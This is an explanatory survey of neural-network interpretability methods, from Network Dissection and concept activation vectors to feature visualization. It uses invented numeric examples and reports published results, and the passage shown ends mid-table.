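# From listed visual concepts to learned feature dictionaries: Network Dissection, the circuits program and sparse autoencoders

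## What it means to list what a neural network represents

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does some task well. People choose the task, the data and the procedure, but they do not choose what the network learns to pick out in its input, and they cannot see it by glancing at the weights. Interpretability research tries to find out what the network picks out. One of the field's long-running projects is to build a concept inventory, a catalogue of the concepts a network represents and where in the network each one is.

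In *Network Dissection*, an early and large example of such a list from MIT, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set out to match parts of image-recognition networks with a set of everyday visual concepts. In one layer of a network that classifies photographs of places, they matched unit 13 with lamps, unit 53 with stairways, unit 138 with heads and unit 215 with castles.

Researchers wanted to list what a network represents before they had systematic methods for doing so. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the history back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread a concept over several neurons. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualized what the filters of an image classifier respond to, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in later ones. In that period researchers worked mostly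 by hand, looking at a neuron and reporting their impression of it. Later methods were more systematic and aimed to cover whole layers, then whole networks.

### Layers, neurons, activations and directions

A network processes its input in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. Each output number comes from one neuron (many papers say "unit"), which multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and, in a very common design, outputs zero if the sum is negative. A neuron's output for a given input is its activation.

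Image networks apply the same neuron at every position of the picture, so one neuron produces a grid of activations. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, distinguishes the activation at a single position from the full grid, which it calls a channel. An inventory does not need separate entries for "lamp in the top left corner" and "lamp in the middle", so it treats each channel as a single neuron.

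Suppose that a layer has three neurons, and that a photograph of a plain grey horse and one of a zebra produce these activations (the numbers are invented):

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey horse | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Zebra | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Neuron 1 does not distinguish the horse from the zebra, but neuron 2 is higher by 4 for the zebra and neuron 3 is higher by 2. The stripes affect both neurons in the ratio two to one, so we can treat their combined effect as a single quantity, twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3. A weighted combination like this is called a direction. With the weights (0, 2, 1), its value is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 for the horse and 2 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 13 for the zebra. The term comes from geometry, since the three activations are the coordinates of a point in space and (0, 2, 1) is an arrow in that space. A single neuron is also a direction, along its own axis. For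 example, neuron 2 is the direction (0, 1, 0).

A layer's activations can also be written as a sum of directions. The zebra's activations equal the horse's plus two times the stripes direction: (2, 5, 3) = (2, 1, 1) + 2 × (0, 2, 1). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes networks in general this way. Each feature *i* has a direction W<sub>i</sub>, and when several features are present with strengths x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on, the layer's activations are x<sub>1</sub>W<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>W<sub>2</sub> + … But (2, 5, 3) can be split up in infinitely many other ways, such as 2, 5 and 3 times the neurons' own axes, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer any of them. There can also be more features than neurons, because a network can store extra features as overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

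Four kinds of network appear often in this literature. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was deep learning's first great practical success. InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a 2014 image classifier from Google with around 10,000 neurons, by Distill's count. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, was trained to match pictures with captions. A transformer language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, predicts text piece by piece. For each piece it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to.

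### Concepts and features

A concept is a property that people have named and can illustrate with examples, such as "striped". In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) defined each concept by a set of examples that the user collects, such as pictures of curly hairstyles and textures for "curly". A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it.

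A network's features need not match human concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes human concepts and machine concepts as overlapping sets, and is most concerned with the machine concepts that lie outside the human set. Its example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and it may have rested on a general pattern that no human player had a concept for. Nobody has yet identified that pattern, so the example is only suggestive. There is stronger evidence from chess, where Schut and colleagues in 2023 extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

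In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe neurons they found in InceptionV1 that respond where a coarse pattern on one side meets fine detail on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. This property is easy to state once noticed, but the group had not expected it, and anyone listing visual concepts beforehand would probably have left it out.

The literature uses neither word consistently. Barez and colleagues let a concept be any distinct, reusable unit of information, nameable or not, and reserve "feature" for the geometric structure in the activations that goes with it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and components of circuits among the things that papers call features. (A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out a computation.)

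Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and were not happy with any of them. The first counts any function of the input, including arbitrary blends such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes a chemical structure that a protein-folding program might detect before chemists do. The third, which they used, defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because a sufficiently large network is usually not available to examine.

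*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the confusion to a single ambiguity. "The stripes feature" can mean either the direction (0, 2, 1) or the stripes in the photograph. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle of a representation and the external property its content. An inventory entry pairs a vehicle with a content, such as unit 13 with lamps, and either part can be wrong.

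Sparse autoencoders have added another sense of "feature". A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Papers such as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) call each unit of the autoencoder a feature by definition. "Dictionary feature" is a safer term for a learned direction because it leaves open whether the network under study represents anything corresponding to it.

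### Five questions for any inventory

Each entry in an inventory of what a network represents is a claim, and the list as a whole is a further claim. The same five questions test these claims for every method, from hand-made lists to learned dictionaries.

1. What does it leave out? The share of what a network represents that an inventory contains is its coverage. Bau and colleagues concede that a neuron scores badly if it matches a concept that their labelled images lack, however plain the match may be to a person. Learned dictionaries do not start from a list of names, but they have gaps of their own. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that an autoencoder cannot reliably recover a concept that is absent or very rare in its training data, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders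 Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the gaps as unpredictable. Coverage is awkward to measure in any case, since the denominator is the complete list that everyone is still trying to write.

2. Do its entries sit on neurons or on directions? One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, and Olah and colleagues rule out a subtle common thread. Such a neuron is polysemantic, and a catalogue with one name per neuron has no good name for it. Directions may pull the meanings apart, at the price of a choice among endlessly many; *Feature Visualization* reported "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". The kind of layer matters as well. Where a network applies its cut-off at zero to each neuron separately, Elhage and colleagues argue, features have some incentive to line up with neurons. In the residual stream one could,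 in principle, scramble all the coordinates, unscramble them in the next set of weights and have the same model, so a single coordinate there has no special claim to a meaning. Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that a network has one correct decomposition at all. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. If they are right, coverage is always relative to a way of cutting the network up.

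3. Are the names right? For one neuron in AlexNet, the procedure of Bau and colleagues produced "crosswalk" where a human annotator had written "horizontal lines". Two such names can fit the same pictures and still lead to different predictions about a photograph of window blinds. Hewitt and colleagues have a similar worry about a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers reported in 2017: its activation tracks the sentiment of a text reasonably well, but probably departs from the human notion in systematic ways, and they would rather give it a new word. The point at which the name enters also differs between methods. Network Dissection starts from names and looks for neurons that fit them. With a sparse autoencoder the directions come first and, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes, the labels come later, by inspection.

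4. What evidence supports each entry? A researcher can compare a neuron's activations with labelled images, look through the inputs that excite it most, generate an artificial image that excites it, or read its weights. These do not carry equal weight. Olah and colleagues complain that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that merely goes along with the object. A neuron for grass will pass for a cow detector as long as every cow in the collection stands in a meadow. The strongest responses can mislead too, because they leave out whatever excites the neuron only moderately.

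5. Does the network use what the inventory lists? A layer can hold information that later layers ignore. Let a neuron in the next layer weight the three neurons of the toy example by 1, −1 and 2. It receives 2 − 1 + 2 = 3 from the horse and 2 − 5 + 6 = 3 from the zebra. If the stripes cancel out like this for every neuron in the next layer, an outsider can still read them off the activations, yet they make no difference to the output. For this reason the definition that *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* takes from Freiesleben has two parts. The part of the model must respond to instances of the concept, and a change to that part must change the role of the concept in the prediction. Bau and colleagues followed their inventory with a study of the causal role of units in 2020. Passing such a test still leaves room for doubt: Barez and colleagues note that a direction which steers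 a language model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only place, or the whole of the way, in which the model represents refusal.

### The main works from 2017 to 2026

The same group of people did much of this research. Chris Olah worked on feature visualization at Google, on circuits at OpenAI and on sparse autoencoders at Anthropic. Anthropic publishes this research on a web page called the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which it says was inspired by the circuits articles that appeared in Distill between March 2020 and April 2021, including *Curve Circuits* (2021). OpenAI also released Microscope, a public collection of neuron visualizations. At OpenAI, Gabriel Goh and colleagues studied neurons in CLIP, and Steven Bills and colleagues later used a language model to write explanations of neurons.

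*Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*, both from Anthropic, applied sparse autoencoders to language models. Other researchers have since built dictionaries for openly available models, including Gemma Scope 2 and a set for the Qwen models. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train a language model to describe activations in ordinary English instead of using a dictionary.

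| Date | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Bau and colleagues, *Network Dissection* | Neurons matched to a list of visual concepts |
| November 2017 | *Feature Visualization* | Images optimized to excite neurons |
| November 2017 | Kim and colleagues, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (TCAV) | Directions for concepts that users define by example |
| March 2020 | Olah and colleagues, *Zoom In* | Features and circuits in InceptionV1 |
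| April 2020 | OpenAI Microscope | Public collection of neuron visualizations |
| September 2020 | Bau and colleagues, follow-up to *Network Dissection* | Causal role of single units |
| January 2021 | *Curve Circuits* | The weights behind curve detectors |
| March 2021 | Goh and colleagues, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* | Neurons in CLIP |
| September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues, *Toy Models of Superposition* | More features than neurons, in small models |
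| May 2023 | Bills and colleagues, *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* | Automatic labels for neurons |
| October 2023 | Anthropic, *Towards Monosemanticity* | Sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer |
| May 2024 | Anthropic, *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet |
| 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | Dictionaries for Google's Gemma models |
| May 2026 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders* | Descriptions of activations in English |

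## Concepts chosen by people: Network Dissection and concept activation vectors

Network Dissection and concept activation vectors appeared within seven months of each other in 2017, and both depend on concepts that people supply. Network Dissection searches a fixed list for the concept that best fits a given neuron, whereas a user of concept activation vectors starts with a concept and looks for the direction in a layer that corresponds to it.

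### The Broden collection

To compare neurons with concepts, Bau and colleagues needed images in which the location of each concept was already marked. They merged five existing collections and called the result Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". By their count it covers 1,197 concepts. Most are objects, parts of objects and scenes, but there are also 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

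Merging the labels involved judgements about which distinctions matter. The group combined synonyms, removed 29 words it considered too general, such as "machine" for a car, and dropped labels with fewer than ten sample images. It also ignored position words such as "left" and "top", so the best available label for a neuron that responds only to left legs is "leg".

### How a neuron gets its name

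Network Dissection runs every Broden image through a trained network without changing the weights. For each neuron, it sets a threshold that only 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed, counted over all positions in all images. The neuron's grid of activations is coarser than the labelled image, so the procedure enlarges the grid to the image's size by interpolation. Every pixel where the enlarged grid exceeds the threshold counts as highlighted.

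Network Dissection then compares the neuron's highlighted pixels with the pixels labelled with each concept. It scores the match by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that are both highlighted and labelled with the concept, divided by the number that are either. It adds up both counts over the whole collection before dividing, and skips images that have no labels of the relevant kind. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the procedure names the neuron after the one with the highest IoU.

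For a made-up neuron and a small collection of 1,000 images with 10,000 pixels each, the threshold highlights 0.5% of the ten million pixels, or 50,000.

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Labelled and highlighted | Labelled or highlighted | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 40,000 | 15,000 | 75,000 | 0.200 |
| Table | 300,000 | 15,000 | 335,000 | 0.045 |
| Wall | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 2,030,000 | 0.010 |

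The inventory lists this neuron as a lamp detector. "Table" also passes, but with a lower score. "Wall" fails, although more highlighted pixels lie on walls than on lamps. It could never pass in this collection, because even if all 50,000 highlighted pixels lay on walls, the IoU would be only 0.025.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. "Lamp" would have passed with about 3,500 of the 50,000 highlighted pixels on lamps, or 7%, though that is still far more than the 200 or so expected if the neuron highlighted pixels at random. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off alters how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank.

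The activation threshold matters more, because it can change a neuron's label. In a longer account of the same work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) examined two neurons, one sensitive to paintings and one to horses. At a looser threshold, the best label for both was "brown". The group chose the tight threshold because it brings out specific concepts, which is reasonable, but the label then describes only the top 0.5% of the neuron's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) later made this their main criticism in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, and computed separate explanations for several activation ranges.

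### Do people agree with the names?

Bau and colleagues checked the names with paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each rater saw 15 images with the patches that most activated the neuron highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had looked at the same neurons in an earlier study. The network was AlexNet, trained to classify places. The columns are its five convolutional layers, from first to last.

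| Source of the phrase | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

These figures cover only neurons for which people had found a valid description, which in the last layer was 194 of 256. Zhou and colleagues report that raters accepted 86% of the procedure's scene labels in that layer and 75% of its object labels, but only 39% of its texture labels, compared with 96% of the human phrases for textures. They attribute the poor result in the first layer to the vocabulary, where Broden's colours and textures gave a good match for only a minority of neurons.

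In the fourth layer, Network Dissection labelled one neuron "crosswalk", while a person labelled it "horizontal lines". The Broden dataset has textures that resemble horizontal lines, but it labels textures only on whole images from a texture collection, so the stripes on a street are labelled "crosswalk" and have no texture label. For another neuron in the same layer, the procedure chose "chequered" and the person chose "windows". So the procedure picks the label that best matches the pixels where the neuron responds, whether that label names an object or a pattern.

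### What the first inventories contained

The labels were good enough to show some patterns. Colours and textures dominate the early layers of AlexNet, and objects and parts become common in the last. A network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs, which never receives colour as input, has almost no colour detectors. Networks trained to recognise places have many object detectors, although nobody gave them object labels. Further training can make the labels out of date. When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained to recognise objects and trained it further on places, 139 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer kept their concept, and one that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector.

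Bau and colleagues also tested whether a wider layer would detect more concepts. They tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 neurons to 768 and simplified the layers after it. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, and the layer had detectors for many more distinct concepts. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, did not significantly increase the number of concepts detected. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts than this, or that further concepts may not help it recognise places. A third possibility, which they do not raise, is that the extra neurons detect things for which Broden has no label. Counting detectors does not distinguish between these explanations.

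### Neurons against random directions

All of this assumes that naming single neurons makes sense, which had been in doubt. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single neurons with random directions in the same layer by finding the images with the highest values for each. With handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a rounded lower stroke, but the top images for a random direction also shared a feature, such as a loop at the lower left. Photographs in AlexNet gave the same impression. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and that single neurons have no special status.

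Bau and colleagues tested this claim by rotating a layer. A rotation replaces each neuron's activation with a weighted sum of all the activations in the layer. It loses no information, because reversing it recovers the original activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a photograph of a lamp produces the activations (4, 0) while a photograph of a staircase produces (0, 4). The first neuron detects lamps and the second detects stairs. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes these activations to roughly (2.8, −2.8) and (2.8, 2.8). The first number is now the same for both photographs, so it no longer distinguishes lamps from stairs.

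If random directions were as meaningful as neurons, a rotated layer should have about as many detectors as before, though perhaps for different concepts. The group applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and counted the detectors again. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. The rotation need not reduce the network's accuracy, because the next layer's weights can undo it. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that retraining can also compensate for the rotation. When they froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones, accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones.

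This is good evidence against the claim of Szegedy and colleagues, and it suggests why they made it. Zhou and colleagues found a rotated direction for heads. Its top images looked highly consistent, but it matched heads less well when they measured it over the whole collection. If even random directions have coherent top images, such images are weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning. Later methods have the same problem because they also rely on top images.

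However, the test compares neurons only with random directions, so it leaves open whether some carefully chosen direction fits a concept better than any neuron does. It also reveals a problem for anyone who wants a complete inventory of a layer's concepts. The rotated layer contains exactly as much information about lamps and stairs as the original, but a neuron-by-neuron list misses most of it.

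### Formulas instead of single names

Some neurons respond to more than a single label can describe. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps Broden and the IoU score but allows an explanation to be a logical formula that combines concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For unit 106 of a network that classifies places, the best single label is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that includes volleyball courts, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields reaches 0.17. The neuron evidently responds to sports fields.

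Allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU across the layer from 0.059 to 0.099. Some increase was inevitable, because a longer formula has more freedom to fit. The search also keeps only the ten best formulas at each step, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that it can miss better ones. Mu and Andreas's manual inspection of 128 neurons is more informative. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic, so no single name would describe them even if the list of concepts were longer.

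### Switching neurons off

A neuron's match with a concept does not show that the network uses the neuron. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does by forcing chosen neurons to output zero. They used VGG-16, a deeper image classifier than AlexNet, with 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer. They also replaced Broden's hand-labelled pixels with labels from a second network, which can mark any of 1,825 concepts in a picture.

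They first removed each neuron separately to measure how much worse the network became at recognising ski resorts. The four neurons that mattered most were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing all four together cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 kinds of place fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept those 20 and removed the other 492, the network still recognised ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy.

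So the network does rely on a small number of these neurons for each class. The experiment is weaker evidence that the neurons' names are correct. If the snow neuron responded to any large white surface, removing it would hurt the network's recognition of ski resorts just as much. The group did check one neuron's name on new data. Unit 150 had an IoU of only 9% with "airplane", but it separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy in a different image collection, so a neuron with a low IoU can still be a useful detector.

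### From a concept to a direction

Kim and colleagues dropped the fixed list. A user who wants to know about stripes collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and runs both through the network. The user then trains a linear classifier, which finds a flat boundary between the two sets of activations in a chosen layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the striped side.

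*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a simpler method, which subtracts the average activations for the random examples from the average for the concept examples. In the previous section's three-neuron layer, if the zebra (2, 5, 3) is the only concept example and the grey horse (2, 1, 1) is the only random example, the result is (0, 4, 2), which is the stripes direction (0, 2, 1) at twice the length.

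The vector shows that someone can read stripes off the activations. Whether stripes affect the output is a separate matter, and for this Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. Before a network reports "zebra" it computes a number for that class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit wins. TCAV measures whether the zebra logit rises if one pushes the activations slightly in the direction of the CAV. In mathematical terms this is a directional derivative,

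S = ∇h(a) · v,

where a is the list of activations for one photograph, h is the function by which the later layers turn them into the zebra logit, and v is the CAV. The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the logit rises with each neuron, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is greater than zero.

Here is the calculation for four zebra photographs, with invented gradients and (0, 2, 1) as the CAV:

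| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | S |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2, 1) | 5 |
| B | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| C | (2, −1, 1) | −1 |
| D | (−1, 3, 0) | 6 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The formal definition scales the CAV to length one, which changes the magnitudes of the values but not their signs. The score uses only the signs, so photograph B counts as much as D, although the logit is six times as sensitive to stripes in D. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the magnitudes instead.

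The linear classifier will return a direction for any set of images, even unrelated ones. To guard against this, the group trains the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with new random counterexamples. A statistical test then checks whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5, and the group discards any concept that fails. In one layer, this test rejected a "dotted" direction that had shown a high score for zebras. The test detects only instability, so a direction that is wrong in the same way in every run will pass. Later users often compare the scores with those of CAVs trained on random images instead of with a fixed 0.5.

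### Captions, saliency maps and an eye disease

Many of the results for well-known image classifiers were expected, such as a high score for "red" with fire engines. Others exposed biases. For example, the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although gender was not one of the network's classes.

To test TCAV where the right answer was known, Kim and colleagues wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on sets of these pictures. In the first set the caption was always right, and in the others a random word replaced it with some fixed probability. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. The group then tested each network on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores agreed. For cucumbers,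 the answer varied between networks, and the TCAV score for the picture rose with accuracy on the caption-free images. The scores closely matched what the networks relied on, though the test involved only two candidate concepts, both added by the experimenters.

They then showed that a popular alternative, the saliency map, fails in the same setting. A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a network's decision. Fifty people on Mechanical Turk looked at saliency maps for two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. The participants identified the more important one 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. They did not see any TCAV scores, so the study did not test how well people read those.

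The last test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade it by specific signs in the retina, and the group used these signs as concepts. At grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors look for and low for an irrelevant one. At grade 1, the scores were also high for a type of aneurysm that belongs to grade 2. This fitted the network's known tendency to grade mild cases as 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1. This is the most persuasive use of TCAV in the paper, but it is also a favourable case, because doctors had drawn up the list of concepts long before.

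### Objections to concept activation vectors

A CAV can represent more than the concept it is labelled with. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, demonstrated this with artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. In one version of the data, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. For a network trained on this version, TCAV gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangles", although the class does not depend on colour, because the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had become similar. The group thinks it unlikely that the network used colour, because it recognised every striped triangle in the test images. This does not quite rule out the use of colour, since a network could treat red as additional evidence for a triangle and never make a mistake on such data. Either way, a user who saw only the score would think that the class depended on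 colour.

Nicolson and colleagues propose comparing the CAVs of related concepts before trusting any of them. If two point in nearly the same direction, the user cannot tell from their scores which concept matters. Kim and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem and suggested training a CAV for one concept against examples of similar concepts, such as striped against dotted and meshed, instead of against random images. Both remedies require the user to know which other concepts to compare.

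The choice of counterexamples matters even without a rival concept. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, show mathematically that a CAV can depend strongly on the non-concept examples, which users tend to pick rather arbitrarily. Nicolson and colleagues encountered this problem with a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. With random images as counterexamples, the CAVs for clinical signs separated concept images from counterexamples with only 50 to 65% accuracy. Using images that experts had marked as lacking the sign raised this to between 60 and 75%. CAVs for rulers and dark corners, which a skin-cancer network ought to ignore, reached 80 to 90%.

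Results can also differ between layers. In the artificial images, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on one class when tested at one layer and a negative influence at the next. Complete disagreement between layers was rare, occurring in 5.5% of the combinations of concept and class there and 2.1% in a network trained on photographs. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, which reveals such conflicts but does not resolve them.

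A more basic worry is that a CAV may pick out something the network ignores, and TCAV may still give it a high score. In the toy layer, the next neuron had the weights 1, −1 and 2, so stripes cancelled out. Suppose the zebra logit depends on the layer only through that neuron. The gradient is then a multiple of (1, −1, 2), and its product with the stripe direction (0, 2, 1) is −2 + 2 = 0, so the TCAV score is correctly 0. But a classifier trained on real examples will not find exactly (0, 2, 1). If it finds (0.1, 2, 1), the product is 0.1. This is tiny but positive for every photograph, and TCAV counts only signs, so the score jumps to 1. The random runs will reveal the error if it changes from run to run, but not if it comes from the concept examples, for instance because most of the striped photographs also show animals and the first neuron responds to animals.

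In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) showed that such false alarms occur in practice. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain artifact, the view through a microscope lens, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. Then they examined the classifier with sets of images in which they had added the artifact to more and more of the melanomas. A linear probe still assigned the artifact up to 12% of the total importance, and this share rose as the artifact and melanoma became more closely linked. The scores from two kinds of CAV stayed high throughout.

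Their own method, ICON, analyses all the listed concepts together, along with the correct answer. It divides the variance in a layer (how much the activations differ between images) among them and, where two concepts overlap, assigns the shared part to the stronger one. It assigned the unused artifact less than 1% in the last two layers. The rule for overlaps is a convention, and it can give too little credit to a concept that the network uses if that concept is correlated with a stronger one. Still, ICON did well on a real question. A network appeared to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

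### Letting an algorithm propose the concepts

These improvements make the answers about a given concept more reliable, but someone still has to think of the concept. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, including Been Kim, who was first author of the TCAV paper, wrote in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) that this severely limits what such methods can discover. Their algorithm, ACE, takes photographs of one class and cuts each into pieces of three sizes to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It feeds each piece to the network and groups the pieces that produce similar activations. Each group serves as the set of examples for a CAV, and TCAV ranks the groups.

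For basketball, the most important group was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Of 50 training images checked for that class, 48 contained a jersey. A person listing concepts for "basketball" might well have written down the ball, the hoop and the court, but not the jerseys. People also found the groups coherent. Asked to spot the odd one out among six images, participants were right 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% with hand-labelled concepts from Broden. They agreed much less on names, with an average of 56% choosing the most common word or a synonym of it.

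ACE is also limited to one class at a time and to concepts that fit into a patch of pixels and recur across many pictures. It can split what people regard as one thing, as when it returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts.

### A feature that nobody listed

For one neuron that Mu and Andreas examined, the best short formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These words have little to do with each other, but the pictures share vertical rails, which Broden has no label for.

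With single labels, Network Dissection can at best record such a neuron under the name of one object that happens to have rails. Bau and colleagues had warned that a neuron will not score well if its concept is missing from Broden, and Zhou and colleagues gave "the corner of a room" as an example of something that is hard to name. But a wrong name is worse than a low score, because it looks like a finding. Someone who reads "cradle" will expect the neuron to respond to a cradle with solid sides and to ignore a barred window. The formula does better because its odd combination of words prompts a person to look at the pictures, though it still took a person to see the rails.

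This neuron is not unusual. Of the 128 neurons inspected, 88 had learned something meaningful. In 28 of those, or 22% of the whole sample, people could see a pattern but the formula combined words that did not belong together, even though the network was trained on the kind of scene that Broden covers best. The figure is rough because it rests on two researchers' judgement of one layer, but it gives some idea of how much a list of more than a thousand concepts leaves out.

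A longer list of concepts helps somewhat. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model to mark concepts in the images, so users can add any word to the list, but they still have to think of the word. Broden is also still in use. *CE-FAM* (2025) used it to compare fairly with other methods, but acknowledged that such concept sets may not always be sufficient.

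TCAV can easily test for rails once someone thinks of the concept. A few dozen photographs of fences and cots would probably be enough, without relabeling Broden. But a user who tests only "metal", "ladder" and "window" gets three scores, none of which shows that a better concept exists. ACE might find one group of railings in the pictures of fire escapes and another in the pictures of cradles, but it would not connect them because it treats each class separately.

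Of these methods, only ICON measures how much of a network's output remains unexplained. Rane and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts a person's age from a brain scan, using a list of 30 concepts such as blood pressure, income and scanner settings. True age accounted for about 77% of the variance in the prediction, and a few of the listed concepts together accounted for less than 1%. Some of the remaining 22% or so may come from listed concepts that the network encodes in a way a linear method cannot detect, and the rest from concepts that are not on the list. ICON cannot separate these two sources, and it gives no indication of what the missing concepts are.

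## Looking at neurons without a list: feature visualization and OpenAI Microscope

A person had to look at the pictures to see that the "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" neuron responds to vertical rails. Feature visualization turns this kind of looking into a method that needs neither labelled images nor a list of concepts. A researcher chooses a neuron, and a program generates an image that the neuron responds to strongly. A person then looks at the image and describes what the neuron responds to, if suitable words exist.

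### Generating an image for a neuron

Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the idea in 2009 under the name activation maximization. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, states the problem as finding the image x that maximizes a(x), the activation of the chosen neuron. Unlike in training, the program keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image.

The program does this by gradient ascent. Starting from random noise, it computes for each pixel how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter. These numbers are the gradient. The program then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats.

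An invented neuron receives the brightness of three neighbouring pixels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with weights −1, 2 and −1, so its gradient is (−1, 2, −1). With a step size of 0.1, each step darkens the outer pixels by 0.1 and brightens the middle one by 0.2, until the outer pixels reach 0 and the middle one reaches 1.

| Step | Left | Middle | Right | Activation |
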